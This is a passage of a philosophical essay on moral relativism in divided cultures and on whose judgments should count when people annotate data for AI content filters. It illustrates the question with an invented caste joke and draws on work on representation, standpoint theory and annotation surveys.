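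If the code is what the majority believes, the majority can never be wrong about morality, and dissidents always are. A reformer who persuades her neighbours one at a time stays wrong until she has persuaded 501 of the 1,000, when she becomes right and the other 499 become wrong, even though her arguments haven't improved. Defining the code as the prevailing norm doesn't help reformers either, because the 600 people who reject arranged marriage would then be mistaken despite being the majority. A conqueror could also change what is right by imposing a new norm.

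Relativists can reply that reformers often appeal to standards their society already accepts. Before the American Civil War, for example, opponents of slavery could point out that it conflicted with their compatriots' own values. *Integrity and Moral Relativism*, a book defending a moderate relativism, finds traditions within Western society for distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate cultural self-criticism. In the invented community, a reformer could argue that the religious law requires a daughter's consent, and that a daughter under heavy pressure hasn't really consented.

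This reply applies only to reformers who want their society to live up to its ideals. Others want new ideals, as the American and French revolutionaries did. In a divided society, people may also disagree about which of its standards are fundamental, with one family citing obedience to parents and another citing consent.

A relativist could define a culture's moral code as whatever its reasonable and well-informed members would accept. But if their judgment has authority because they are reasonable and well informed, it is unclear why outsiders with the same qualities should have none. Including those outsiders would bring the theory close to the universal morality that relativists reject.

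#### Smaller groups

Relativists could instead give each subgroup its own code. This suits a community split into two separate villages, but most people belong to several overlapping groups. Suppose a woman belongs to a congregation that requires obedience to parents and a women's association that condemns it. If both codes determine what is right for her, obeying her parents is both right and wrong. A relativist might accept that she faces a genuine dilemma, but would still need to explain what she should do.

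Dividing the groups further doesn't clearly solve this. The young women in the congregation may disagree with each other, and those who went to university may disagree among themselves too. Ten yes-or-no characteristics, such as whether someone is married or has a degree, produce 1,024 combinations, more than the number of people in the community. The familiar categories aren't a natural place to stop either, since members of the same ethnic group disagree about values almost as often as randomly chosen people from the same country do.

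If a culture is divided into smaller and smaller groups until each has one member, relativism becomes subjectivism, the view that moral truth depends on the individual. Nobody then faces contradictory group codes, but relativists lose what many of them see as their main advantage, a morality that is shared without being universal. Subjectivists also have to explain how people can discover that their own moral views were mistaken, as most people think they have.

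Ordinary intuitions also make disagreement within a culture awkward for relativists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments in which people were more likely to say that only one side of a moral dispute could be right if both sides came from the same culture. This makes sense if people assume that members of a culture share a moral framework, but that assumption may be false in a divided culture.

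### Replies from Harman, Wong and Velleman

The philosopher Gilbert Harman avoids some of these problems by starting from agreements instead of cultures. In a 1975 paper, translated as *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (2015), he argues that morality arises when people each intend to follow certain principles on the understanding that the others do too. The agreement can be implicit. On this view, saying that someone ought to do something makes sense only relative to such an agreement, just as a dog is large only compared with some class of dogs.

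Harman imagines a contented employee of a murder business who was raised to respect only members of the "family". He thinks it would be a misuse of language to say that this man ought not to kill a bank manager, because our moral reasons carry no weight with him. In his view, we can still call the man a criminal and say that the killing was wrong.

Harman (1978) argues in *What Is Moral Relativism?* that a moral demand applies to people only if they accept it, or if they fail to accept it only because of factual ignorance, a failure to think something through, or a mental defect such as irrationality. On this view, dissidents are not wrong by definition. If a daughter understands the facts, reasons well and still rejects the rule that parents choose, the rule doesn't bind her, however many of her neighbours accept it.

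He also considers people with several allegiances, who can accept two moralities that make conflicting demands. His example is Antigone, who in Greek tragedy buries her brother against the king's orders. On his account, two apparently conflicting judgments about what she ought to do can both be true, each relative to a morality she accepts. This removes the logical contradiction but doesn't settle what she should do.

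Harman's theory protects the daughter but limits what she can correctly say to her parents. If they too are informed and rational, and accept nothing that counts against arranged marriage, she can't correctly tell them that they ought to stop arranging marriages. She could still call the institution unjust, because Harman applies his relativism only to judgments about what people ought to do. But he leaves open whether some moralities are objectively better than others, so his theory doesn't establish what would make that claim true.

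How people came to agree also matters. A daughter who depends on her parents for a home may go along with a rule because she has too much to lose by resisting. Her agreement may be prudent, but it probably does not give the rule moral authority.

More importantly for cultural relativism, Harman's moralities needn't have the same boundaries as any culture. He suspects that some professional criminals in the United States rationally reject the demand not to kill, and that it therefore doesn't apply to them. His theory avoids the objection about reformers by making the demands that apply to individuals depend on their own commitments, but this doesn't support the claim that a culture's code binds everyone in the culture.

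David Wong gives culture a larger role but limits what it can make right. He defends a "pluralistic relativism", on which more than one morality is true, but every true morality must promote both social cooperation and individual flourishing, given what human beings are like. A code that allowed parents to force an unwilling daughter to marry might fail this test. If so, a reformer who opposed it would be right even if the other 999 people disagreed.

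But if daughters can refuse without serious consequences, a code in which parents choose and one in which children choose might both meet Wong's standards for an adequate morality. Wong leaves the choice between such codes to the culture, and this culture is divided. He can explain why both sides may be reasonable, since they may share values but rank family and freedom differently. He also argues that any adequate morality includes "accommodation", which means staying on peaceful terms with people who disagree, learning from them and looking for compromises. This is sensible advice for the community, but it doesn't settle whether a daughter wrongs her parents by refusing.

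Velleman (2015), in *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, argues that a community's customs are rationally binding on its members. As Kauppinen (2015) explains in a review of the book, the argument is that people are social animals who need to make sense of each other, and can do so only if they mostly feel and act in ways that others around them find ordinary. This gives each member a reason to follow the local customs.

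One strength of Velleman's theory is that it allows for real disagreement inside a culture. He thinks people can disagree about an action only if they have it in common. Russian, for instance, distinguishes an outright lie from *vranyo*, an untruth that listeners are supposed to pretend to believe, so Russian and English speakers don't have quite the same action of lying. Neighbours who all grew up with arranged marriage do share the practice, and can disagree about whether it is right.

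But the need to be understood gives weaker support to one side of a dispute when the dispute is well known. Everyone in the invented community can understand a daughter who refuses, even if she may shock the neighbours, because 600 of them share her view. Velleman also allows that people can have reason to do things that others can't interpret, because they need to make sense to themselves. He describes this as a minimal community of one person, which brings back the individual standpoint that relativists hoped to avoid.

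Kauppinen objects that an action isn't justified by being ordinary. If police ordinarily arrest Black people brutally, for example, that is the problem. Velleman can answer that brutality doesn't serve what people ordinarily want from an arrest, and that some customs help people interact better than others do. His theory therefore allows for moral progress. Still, on his theory, people's reasons for following a custom come from what those around them share, and the review sets aside the complications of belonging to more than one community.

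### Who makes a culture look unified?

Some critics blame these difficulties on the false idea that cultures are separate and uniform. Anthropologists once tended to imagine them this way, like the coloured rectangles in a Piet Mondrian painting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that an animated Jackson Pollock painting, with tangled, moving lines, would be more accurate.

Michele Moody-Adams, who defends moral objectivity in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), criticizes simple claims about moral differences between cultures. One objection is that to call a belief representative of a culture, researchers have to treat some members' opinions as authoritative and play down internal conflict. In the invented community, a researcher who relied on heads of families might report that "these people believe in arranged marriage", but the report would depend on a prior judgment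 about whose beliefs counted.

In *Essence of Culture and a Sense of History* (2020), Uma Narayan makes the feminist argument that some forms of relativism oversimplify cultures in the same way that generalisations about the essence of women oversimplify women. She is especially wary of sharp contrasts between "Western" and "Third World" cultures. If rejecting arranged marriage is seen as Western, people can dismiss a local woman who rejects it as unrepresentative of her own culture, and can keep claiming that the culture agrees however many of its members dissent.

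People can also disagree about who belongs to a culture. Benhabib (2018), in *The Claims of Culture*, argues that cultures are divided by conflicts over their own boundaries. Suppose 600 members of a community oppose arranged marriage and 400 support it. If 250 of the opponents have chosen their own spouses and the community stops counting them as members, supporters become the majority, with 400 of 750 people (53%), although nobody has changed their mind.

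Describing a norm can also help to create it. If schools teach the researcher's account, young people may become more confident that their neighbours believe in arranged marriage and would disapprove of refusal. On Bicchieri's theory, those expectations help sustain the norm, so a report that was wrong about people's beliefs could still strengthen it.

These criticisms count heavily against the idea that a culture has one set of beliefs, but they don't show that its norms are imaginary. A norm that began with a misleading book or a few powerful families still affects a daughter's life. People on both sides may also share a great deal, including knowledge of how families propose a match and what a refusal means, and they need some of this to argue about the practice at all.

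The reply doesn't justify every claim about a culture's norms. Bicchieri's approach allows for different expectations within one population, a strength that the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Norms in the Wild* emphasises. Suppose half the families expected disapproval if a daughter refused a match, and the other half expected disapproval if her parents arranged one. There would be two local norms and no norm for the whole community, even if everyone used the same wedding rituals.

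In the original example, people across the community share the expectations, so the community has a norm without a consensus. An accurate account would report that parents usually choose, that people expect disapproval if they refuse, and that 600 of the 1,000 would prefer a different rule. A daughter could learn from this account what might happen to her if she refused, but she would need a further moral argument to decide whether refusing was wrong.

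## Whose judgments should count?

Nobody's judgment should count most on every question. A person may deserve a say because they are an equal member of society, because a decision affects them, because they know something relevant, or because they belong to a group with a right to control how others portray it. These four reasons often apply to different people.

Suppose an Indian comedian posts a joke that a filthy flat looks as if people of a certain caste live there. Castes are hereditary groups with a traditional ranking and occupations. This one is near the bottom of the ranking, and its members used to clean streets and latrines. A developer building a content filter must decide whether to label the joke as insulting to the caste. The developer could ask members of the caste, a cross-section of Indians, religious scholars or Indians living abroad.

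### Equal membership

When people want incompatible things, they rarely agree on a standard for deciding whose wishes matter more. Counting each person once avoids the need for one and prevents anyone from deciding that some people deserve less than one vote. In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, Mansbridge (1999) calls settling such conflicts the aggregative function of democracy, and argues that each interest should have power in proportion to the number of people who share it. By this standard, a random sample of Indians should judge the joke, with one vote each.

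A small group can hardly affect the result of such a vote. If the caste makes up 2% of the country, and 90% of its members find the joke insulting compared with 30% of everyone else, the national figure is 31.2%. If only 10% of the caste objected, it would be 29.6%. A survey of a thousand people has a margin of error of about three points, so its overall result couldn't show whether almost all of the caste objects or only a few members do.

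Mansbridge thinks proportional power is close enough to legitimate if strong rights protect minorities and if groups either share power or have interests that cut across each other, so that opponents on one issue are allies on the next. Such alliances are unlikely when the task is labelling jokes. The caste will be a small minority every time a joke is about it, so it has to depend mainly on the protection of rights.

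### Being affected

Left-handed people have no special claim to be heard on most subjects, but Mansbridge thinks their perspective matters when a decision concerns the design of surgical instruments. It seems unfair for right-handed people to choose instruments that only left-handed surgeons will struggle with. Similarly, people who hear jokes about their caste at work will be harmed most if the filter lets such jokes through.

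But the comedian is affected too, and may lose income if the filter deletes the joke. Both sides have a stake that could distort their judgment. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) compared annotators' labels for posts about their own group with outsiders' labels for the same posts. Insiders had a mild tendency to see more hate, though not in every group. The paper says that they "overestimate" it, but the comparison shows only that insiders and outsiders differ, and the outsiders may have missed some of the hate.

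Some evidence suggests that outsiders miss things. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) describes a study of bullying that compared the labels people gave their own posts with labels from third parties. The third parties were more cautious and less likely to notice implicit references to bullying.

A developer can still weigh how much each side stands to lose. Giving up one joke harms a person less than hearing a hundred like it, but losing a career may harm them as much or more. Developers therefore have good reason to hear the people affected, but much less reason to assume that those people are right.

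### Knowledge

Members of the caste may also know more about the insult. Díaz and colleagues treat lived experience as a form of expertise and note that among people who have experienced online abuse, women are more likely than men to identify it as abuse.

Standpoint theory, which developed largely within feminist philosophy, generalises this idea. According to a summary quoted by the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò in an essay for *The Philosopher*, the theory holds that what people know depends on their social position, that marginalised people have advantages in gaining some kinds of knowledge, and that research should take account of both. For example, a cleaner whose employer keeps a separate cup for her has had to think about caste in a way her employer may never have.

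Prejudice can also make outsiders worse judges. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), novice annotators were somewhat more inclined to label a post as hate speech if it mentioned a group they considered competent. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) cites research by Roussos and Dovidio in which people with more anti-Black prejudice were less likely to see speech against Black people as a hate crime and more likely to defend it as free speech. If caste prejudice works the same way, people who look down on the caste will be the least likely to notice that the joke is insulting.

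The obvious objection is that belonging to a disadvantaged group doesn't guarantee any particular knowledge. Some members accept the prejudices against them, and others have escaped the worst treatment. Experience can also mislead people. Díaz and colleagues describe a study in which medical experts were more likely than non-experts to say that a text stated a medical fact when it didn't, because they already knew the fact was true. Someone who has often heard their caste's name used as an insult might likewise hear an insult in a harmless remark.

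Standpoint theorists can reply that people gain the advantage only by reflecting on their experience, often with others. If so, a developer should look for the knowledge itself instead of using caste as a proxy. Díaz and colleagues cite work by Waseem in which labels from feminist and antiracist activists produced better models of hate speech, although these annotators shared activism rather than a demographic trait. Activists also tend to share political opinions, so their agreement isn't necessarily a sign of knowledge.

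### A group's right to govern its own representation

A group can claim authority over outsiders' depictions of it even if they are factually accurate. In *Cultural Authenticity*, van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026) call a community's power to define itself "representational agency". They point out that outsiders have often documented the cultures of poorer countries, making them look exotic and leaving out their members' views.

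Indigenous peoples have developed this claim furthest. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles of collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, a people could refuse to let a developer train a system on recordings of its ceremonies, even if the recordings were accurate. The other three grounds concern whose judgment to seek once a project exists, while this one also allows a group to reject the project.

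But someone has to exercise the right on the group's behalf. An Indigenous nation may have a council that its members recognise. A caste of several million people may have many associations and politicians, but nobody authorised by all its members. Townsend and Lupin discuss people whom others take to speak for a group, although neither those people nor the group see them as its spokesperson. Philosophy Talk's *Who Speaks For You?* (2024), introducing the philosopher Wendy Salkin's work on informal representatives, notes that some people are drafted into the role. An annotator who ticks a box for caste on a recruitment form could come to represent millions of people in this way without knowing it.

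A right to control representation could also protect the powerful. A religious group, for example, might use it to stop former members from describing abuse. One answer is to limit the group's authority. According to a handbook quoted on the blog Reading and Walking, Māori people understand their autonomy as "relative, not absolute", meaning self-determination in relation to others. On that view, a group can have the final say over its ceremonies but no say over what members reveal about its leaders.

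### Standing for people and acting for them

All four grounds may lead a developer to recruit members of the caste. But a few recruits don't represent the rest just because they share a caste. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished acting for people from standing for them by resembling them, which is known as descriptive representation.

New Hampshire had more women legislators than any other state, but most of them didn't see themselves as acting for women, according to research by Irene Diamond that Mansbridge describes. The state paid legislators only $200 a year in 1972, and many of the women were older homemakers with little interest in a political career.

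Mansbridge accepts that resemblance isn't enough, but thinks Pitkin's criticism mostly applies to an assembly that is a random sample of the whole population. Such an assembly would probably have less skill and experience than an elected one. A more common arrangement reserves some seats for groups that would otherwise have too few, such as India's scheduled castes, the official category for castes once treated as "untouchable". The loss of skill is then very small, and it matters even less for annotation, since judging a joke takes less training than writing a law.

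She argues that descriptive representation is most useful in four situations. Two of them concern the quality of discussion:

- **Mistrust.** People may speak more openly to someone who shares their experience. A street cleaner might tell another member of the caste which jokes hurt, but not an interviewer from a higher caste.
- **Unsettled interests.** When an issue is new, a group has no agreed position for an outsider to repeat. For example, few people have a settled view on AI-generated caricatures of their caste, so it helps to have someone present who can react from experience.

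The other two situations are a history of treating a group as unfit to rule and a group's doubts about whether institutions are legitimate. In both, having members of the group in positions of authority can be valuable even if it doesn't change any decisions.

Critics ask which groups would qualify for seats, since Lithuanians and redheads could demand them too. Mansbridge offers three tests: whether the group has fewer members in the assembly than chance would produce, whether its members consider themselves able to represent themselves, and whether a dominant group has ever deliberately made it hard for them to do so. Unlike redheads, low castes in India have a strong case on all three.

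#### One member is rarely enough

Mansbridge thinks groups usually need several representatives, even though one person can in theory contribute an insight that everybody else has overlooked. Her reasons are that members disagree, come up with more ideas together, and may not dare to voice an unpopular opinion alone. Having a single representative also encourages essentialism, the assumption that all members of a group share some basic nature.

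Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2025), in *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way*, report that their team of ten researchers brings insights from twelve cultures, based on the countries where they live or come from. In one hypothetical example, a Romanian boy asks an AI system for male role models and it suggests the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. One Romanian on a team is enough to catch that mistake, but not to describe how Romanians disagree about communist rule.

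#### Who is already in the room

Even several representatives can be unusual in the same way. Táíwò describes a journalist, Helen, who offered him a story because she had "no idea what it's like to be Black". He is Black, but he is also a professor and didn't grow up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind. He thinks that if he had, they would probably never have spoken on the phone.

He argues that universities, newsrooms and conference rooms filter out most of the people who suffer from an injustice. Those who get in are often there because their lives have been different from those of the rest of the group. Deferring to them may be better than ignoring the group, but it can lead to elite capture, in which a group's most advantaged members control its agenda and resources.

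Two Indian datasets show how this filter can affect annotation. *IndiBias* (2024), which tests language models for social biases in India, had five annotators aged 20 to 35. Two were studying for doctorates in computer science and engineering, and three had degrees in computer applications. *The Uli Dataset* (2023), a collection of posts for detecting online gender-based abuse, deliberately recruited people with experience of the subject. At least a third of its annotators identified as Muslim or Dalit, a name chosen by many people from castes once treated as untouchable.

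The Uli annotators probably knew much more about abuse than a typical panel. But most were activists on gender and sexuality, and most came from large cities such as Delhi and Bangalore. A Dalit activist in Bangalore and a street cleaner in a small town may see the joke very differently, and only the activist is likely to hear that a project needs annotators. She may still be the better choice for some tasks, such as one about online slang. Mansbridge (2023) notes in *Contingent Yes Revisited* that the best descriptive representative depends on the context.

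Táíwò would rather change who takes part in a discussion than defer to whoever is already there. He gives the example of Flint, Michigan, where officials insisted that the tap water was safe. Residents could see and smell that something was wrong, but they needed laboratories to prove it. They worked with scientists, distributed sampling kits to their neighbours and exposed the contamination. A developer could similarly pay members of the caste to find and interview people who would never join an annotation platform.

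#### When outsiders speak

Should people outside the caste say nothing about the joke? Alcoff (1991), in *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, discusses Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote in the first person as Native Canadian women. In 1988 a group of Native writers asked her to "move over" because her books were making it harder for Native authors to be heard, and she agreed.

Alcoff thinks people should sometimes speak for others, because those without a platform might go unheard if everyone spoke only for themselves. She suggests that people who want to speak for others examine why they want to, how their own position affects what they say, whether they are accountable for it, and what effect their words will have.

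The same considerations apply to a developer. The Uli dataset paper lists every annotator as a co-author except one who asked for anonymity, so readers know who made most of the judgments and can question them. A developer who consults nobody isn't neutral, because the default answers of AI models already suit some people better than others. Wightman and colleagues found that in Europe they better suit richer and better-educated people.

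### Dissenters inside the group

Giving a group more control over how others represent it can leave some of its members with less control. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, Okin points to a tension between feminists' aim of equality for women and multiculturalists' aim of preserving disadvantaged cultures. Group rights tend to strengthen a group's leaders, who are often older men. According to a Times Higher Education review of the debate, Yael Tamir similarly argues that leaders suppress internal dissent to present a united front. If a developer asks a caste's leaders to nominate annotators, the annotators may agree because the leaders left out people who would have disagreed.

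The political theorist Chandran Kukathas is much more willing to leave groups alone. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he argues that a group's authority rests on its members' willingness to stay, so members mainly need the freedom to leave. Nobody then has to decide which customs are acceptable and impose that decision on everyone. This matters for AI companies because a company that tried to reform a community through its chatbot could have more influence than any of the community's own leaders, and the community couldn't vote it out.

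Okin replies that leaving can be very hard for the people who most need to. A woman who married young may have no money, little schooling and nowhere to go. Leaving protects even less against misrepresentation. If she moves to another city and cuts off contact with her family, others may still see her as a member of the caste, and a chatbot may still tell them what women of her caste believe.

In *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), Ayelet Shachar argues that because people are both members of their group and citizens, neither the group nor the state should have complete control over them. Instead, the two should share authority within each area of law. For example, a religious body might decide whether a couple is married, while the state decides how they share their property if they divorce. Members should also be able to turn to the other authority if one fails them, which gives both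 a reason to treat them well.

Developers could divide authority in this way. For example, a caste association might decide whether a dataset may include the community's songs and rituals, while women from the caste judge texts about marriage, in private and without needing the association's approval. But the developer would still decide who judges what and choose the panels, so members would also need somebody independent to complain to.

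Okin also proposed giving younger women a place in negotiations over group rights, because older women may have accepted the group's hierarchy. Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, replies that this "smacks just a little" of divide and rule. He adds that liberal values aren't foreign to many formerly colonised peoples and don't belong only to the young. Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, warns that a community under constant ridicule or pressure is likely to close ranks and lose the confidence to change. Herr (2004), in *A Third World Feminist Defense of Multiculturalism*, reads Okin as answering the question in her own title with an unqualified yes, though Okin denied that a simple answer was possible.

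These replies suggest recruiting people of all ages and opinions, without presenting dissenters as the only authentic members of their community. They give a developer no reason to leave dissenters out. Parekh's warning also implies that annotators may hide their disagreements if a developer consults them while outsiders are attacking their community.

### Who should judge the joke?

For the joke about the filthy flat, the four grounds support the four possible panels to different degrees:

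| Ground | Members of the caste | National sample | Religious scholars | Indians abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal membership | In proportion to their numbers | Strong support | In proportion to their numbers | Depends on whether emigrants still count as members |
| Being affected | Strong support | Some support, as readers and fellow comedians | Little support | Strong only for members of the caste |
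| Knowledge | How people use the insult and how it feels | How most Indians would take the joke | What religious texts say about caste | How caste prejudice works abroad |
| A group's right | Strong support | Only if the nation is the relevant group | Only if members of the caste accept their authority | Little support on their own |

Three of the grounds favour members of the caste. Equal membership favours the national sample. In the invented figures, only 31% of the country finds the joke insulting, so that sample would probably label it harmless. The disagreement partly disappears if the developer specifies the question. "Would most Indians call this insulting?" is a question for the national sample, while "Does this humiliate the people it's about?" is mainly a question for members of the caste.

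Religious scholars are a poor choice for judging the joke. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) recommends consulting local religious scholars in the United Arab Emirates, where the concern is that AI systems will misinterpret sacred texts. That use of their expertise is sensible. But scholars don't learn from scripture how a street cleaner feels about the joke, and a scholar from a high caste may have benefited from the ranking that makes it funny.

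It is hard to judge how well emigrants represent their home country without knowing who left. Táíwò contrasts about 112,000 Nigerian-Americans who have advanced degrees with 82 million Nigerians who live on less than a dollar a day. If emigration from India selects for caste as well as education, a panel of Indians abroad may include almost nobody from the caste in the joke.

Other texts are more difficult. *The ComMA Dataset V0.2* (2021), a collection of comments labelled for aggression and bias, includes this one: "All of us Hindus are one, what is this Brahman, Namashudra etc.?" Brahmans are at the top of the traditional caste ranking, and Namashudras are a Dalit community from Bengal. The commenter wants Hindus to identify simply as Hindus, and the dataset's guidelines give this as an example of a comment that isn't casteist.

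That is a natural reading, since the comment rejects caste divisions. But one Namashudra might welcome it as a call for equality, while another might hear a demand to stop talking about discrimination. Both sides would then include people who are affected and who know about caste. The comment also assumes that they are all Hindus, which some would dispute. In 1956 the Dalit leader B. R. Ambedkar and hundreds of thousands of his followers left Hinduism for Buddhism. Asking Hindu scholars to settle the matter would assume an answer to part of the dispute.

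The meaning of a word can also depend on who says it. *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026), which labels harmful content in Punjabi songs, warns that references to caste may be discriminatory or may simply express identity. A singer can use the name of their own caste with pride even if others use it as an insult. Annotators of any caste may be unable to tell which is meant if they see only one line of the song.

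### What people want AI to represent

Between September 2024 and January 2025, van Liemt and colleagues surveyed 5,629 people in 13 countries about culture and generative AI. From a list of 19 identities, participants chose the three that mattered most to their culture. Religion or tradition was the most common choice (48%), followed by family (39%), nationality (36%) and ethnicity or tribe (34%). Projects that use country as a proxy for culture therefore rely on an identity that most participants didn't put in their top three.

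Only 12% of participants in India, about 60 people, chose caste. Across all countries, 65% of those who chose it also considered it a sensitive subject for AI to depict. The figure was nearly the same for religion (66%) and lower for nationality (53%). The published results don't include participants' own castes, so the people who chose caste could be proud members of high castes, people who suffer from caste prejudice, or a mix of the two.

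The survey also asked participants whether there were aspects of their culture that AI tools should never represent. The share who said yes ranged from 23% in Mexico to 43% in Cameroon. Their examples included prayers, sacred objects and traumatic historical events. One participant in the UAE named the pyramids and other Egyptian monuments, which shows that where people live can be a poor guide to the culture they have in mind.

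In India, 39% said yes, 39% said no and the rest weren't sure. These results don't clearly support the paper's proposal for regional settings that would make a model more or less likely to refuse a request depending on the user's location. A stricter setting for India would impose one group's wishes on another of equal size. The paper includes the caveat that national averages can erase minorities and create new stereotypes. Its Indian sample was also narrow, because participants had to be online and answer in English.

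*Cultural Authenticity* has a similar problem. It used the same survey to work out what people in nine countries consider important in their culture, but it combined each country's answers into one list of priorities. A caste that makes up 2% of the participants could hardly change that list, so the method gives countries more say in how their culture is described than it gives the communities inside them. The paper also compared the survey results with descriptions by three AI models. The models made almost identical errors (a correlation above 0.97), which suggests that asking a second model is a poor way to check the first.

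Neither paper reports asking people who should make these decisions. Participants in the five-country survey by Zhang and colleagues chose which of four answers to a prompt they preferred, but they weren't asked whose preferences a chatbot should follow. Someone might prefer answers that match their own views on marriage and still think a chatbot should follow Dalits' views on caste.

### When a fair panel is wrong

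A panel can be fair and still reach a morally wrong conclusion. If 69% of Indians see nothing insulting in the joke, an ideal random sample will match that figure. But the figure won't show that the caste has no reason to complain, just as a norm's popularity doesn't make it right. Conversely, a developer in California might correctly see that the joke is cruel and still have no right to decide what Indians may post.

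A fair procedure can give people a reason to accept, at least for a time, a decision they think is mistaken. How much they should accept depends on the limits the procedure must stay within.

#### Rights

Rights rule out some outcomes regardless of how people vote. India's constitution abolished untouchability, and a 1989 law makes it a crime to intentionally insult a member of a scheduled caste in public view in order to humiliate them. Such a law protects the targets of insults even if they are few, unpopular or poorly represented on a panel of annotators.

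However, people disagree about which rights exist and how far they extend. The comedian has a right to free expression, but someone has to decide whether the joke goes beyond that right. So we still have to ask whose judgment counts, though on a narrower issue.

#### Deliberation

Another safeguard is to have annotators explain their reasons to each other before they decide. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), annotators who worked together on hate speech labels came to understand each other's perspectives better. A person who saw nothing wrong with the joke might change their mind after hearing from someone whose schoolmates used to tell it.

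Few projects have annotators discuss their disagreements. In a survey of hate speech datasets, *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) counted 48 that settled disagreements by simple majority and eight that held meetings. Discussion has risks. A street cleaner may not want to contradict a professor, and a confident speaker can persuade a whole panel of something false. Collecting private answers before and after the discussion would show who changed their mind, but not whether they were right to change it.

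#### Purpose

The purpose of a system also limits whose opinions are relevant. If a platform has already banned insults based on caste, annotators only have to apply the ban, whereas researchers who want to measure prejudice need answers from prejudiced people too. More than half of the datasets in *Web(er) of Hate* have no information about who annotated them, so it is hard to check whether the annotators suited the purpose.

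The purpose that annotations serve can be unjust. Suppose a government wants a filter that removes complaints about caste discrimination because they damage the country's reputation. A well-chosen panel of annotators could identify those complaints very accurately, but that would only make the filter more effective. The objection has to be that the filter's purpose violates people's right to complain about how others treat them.
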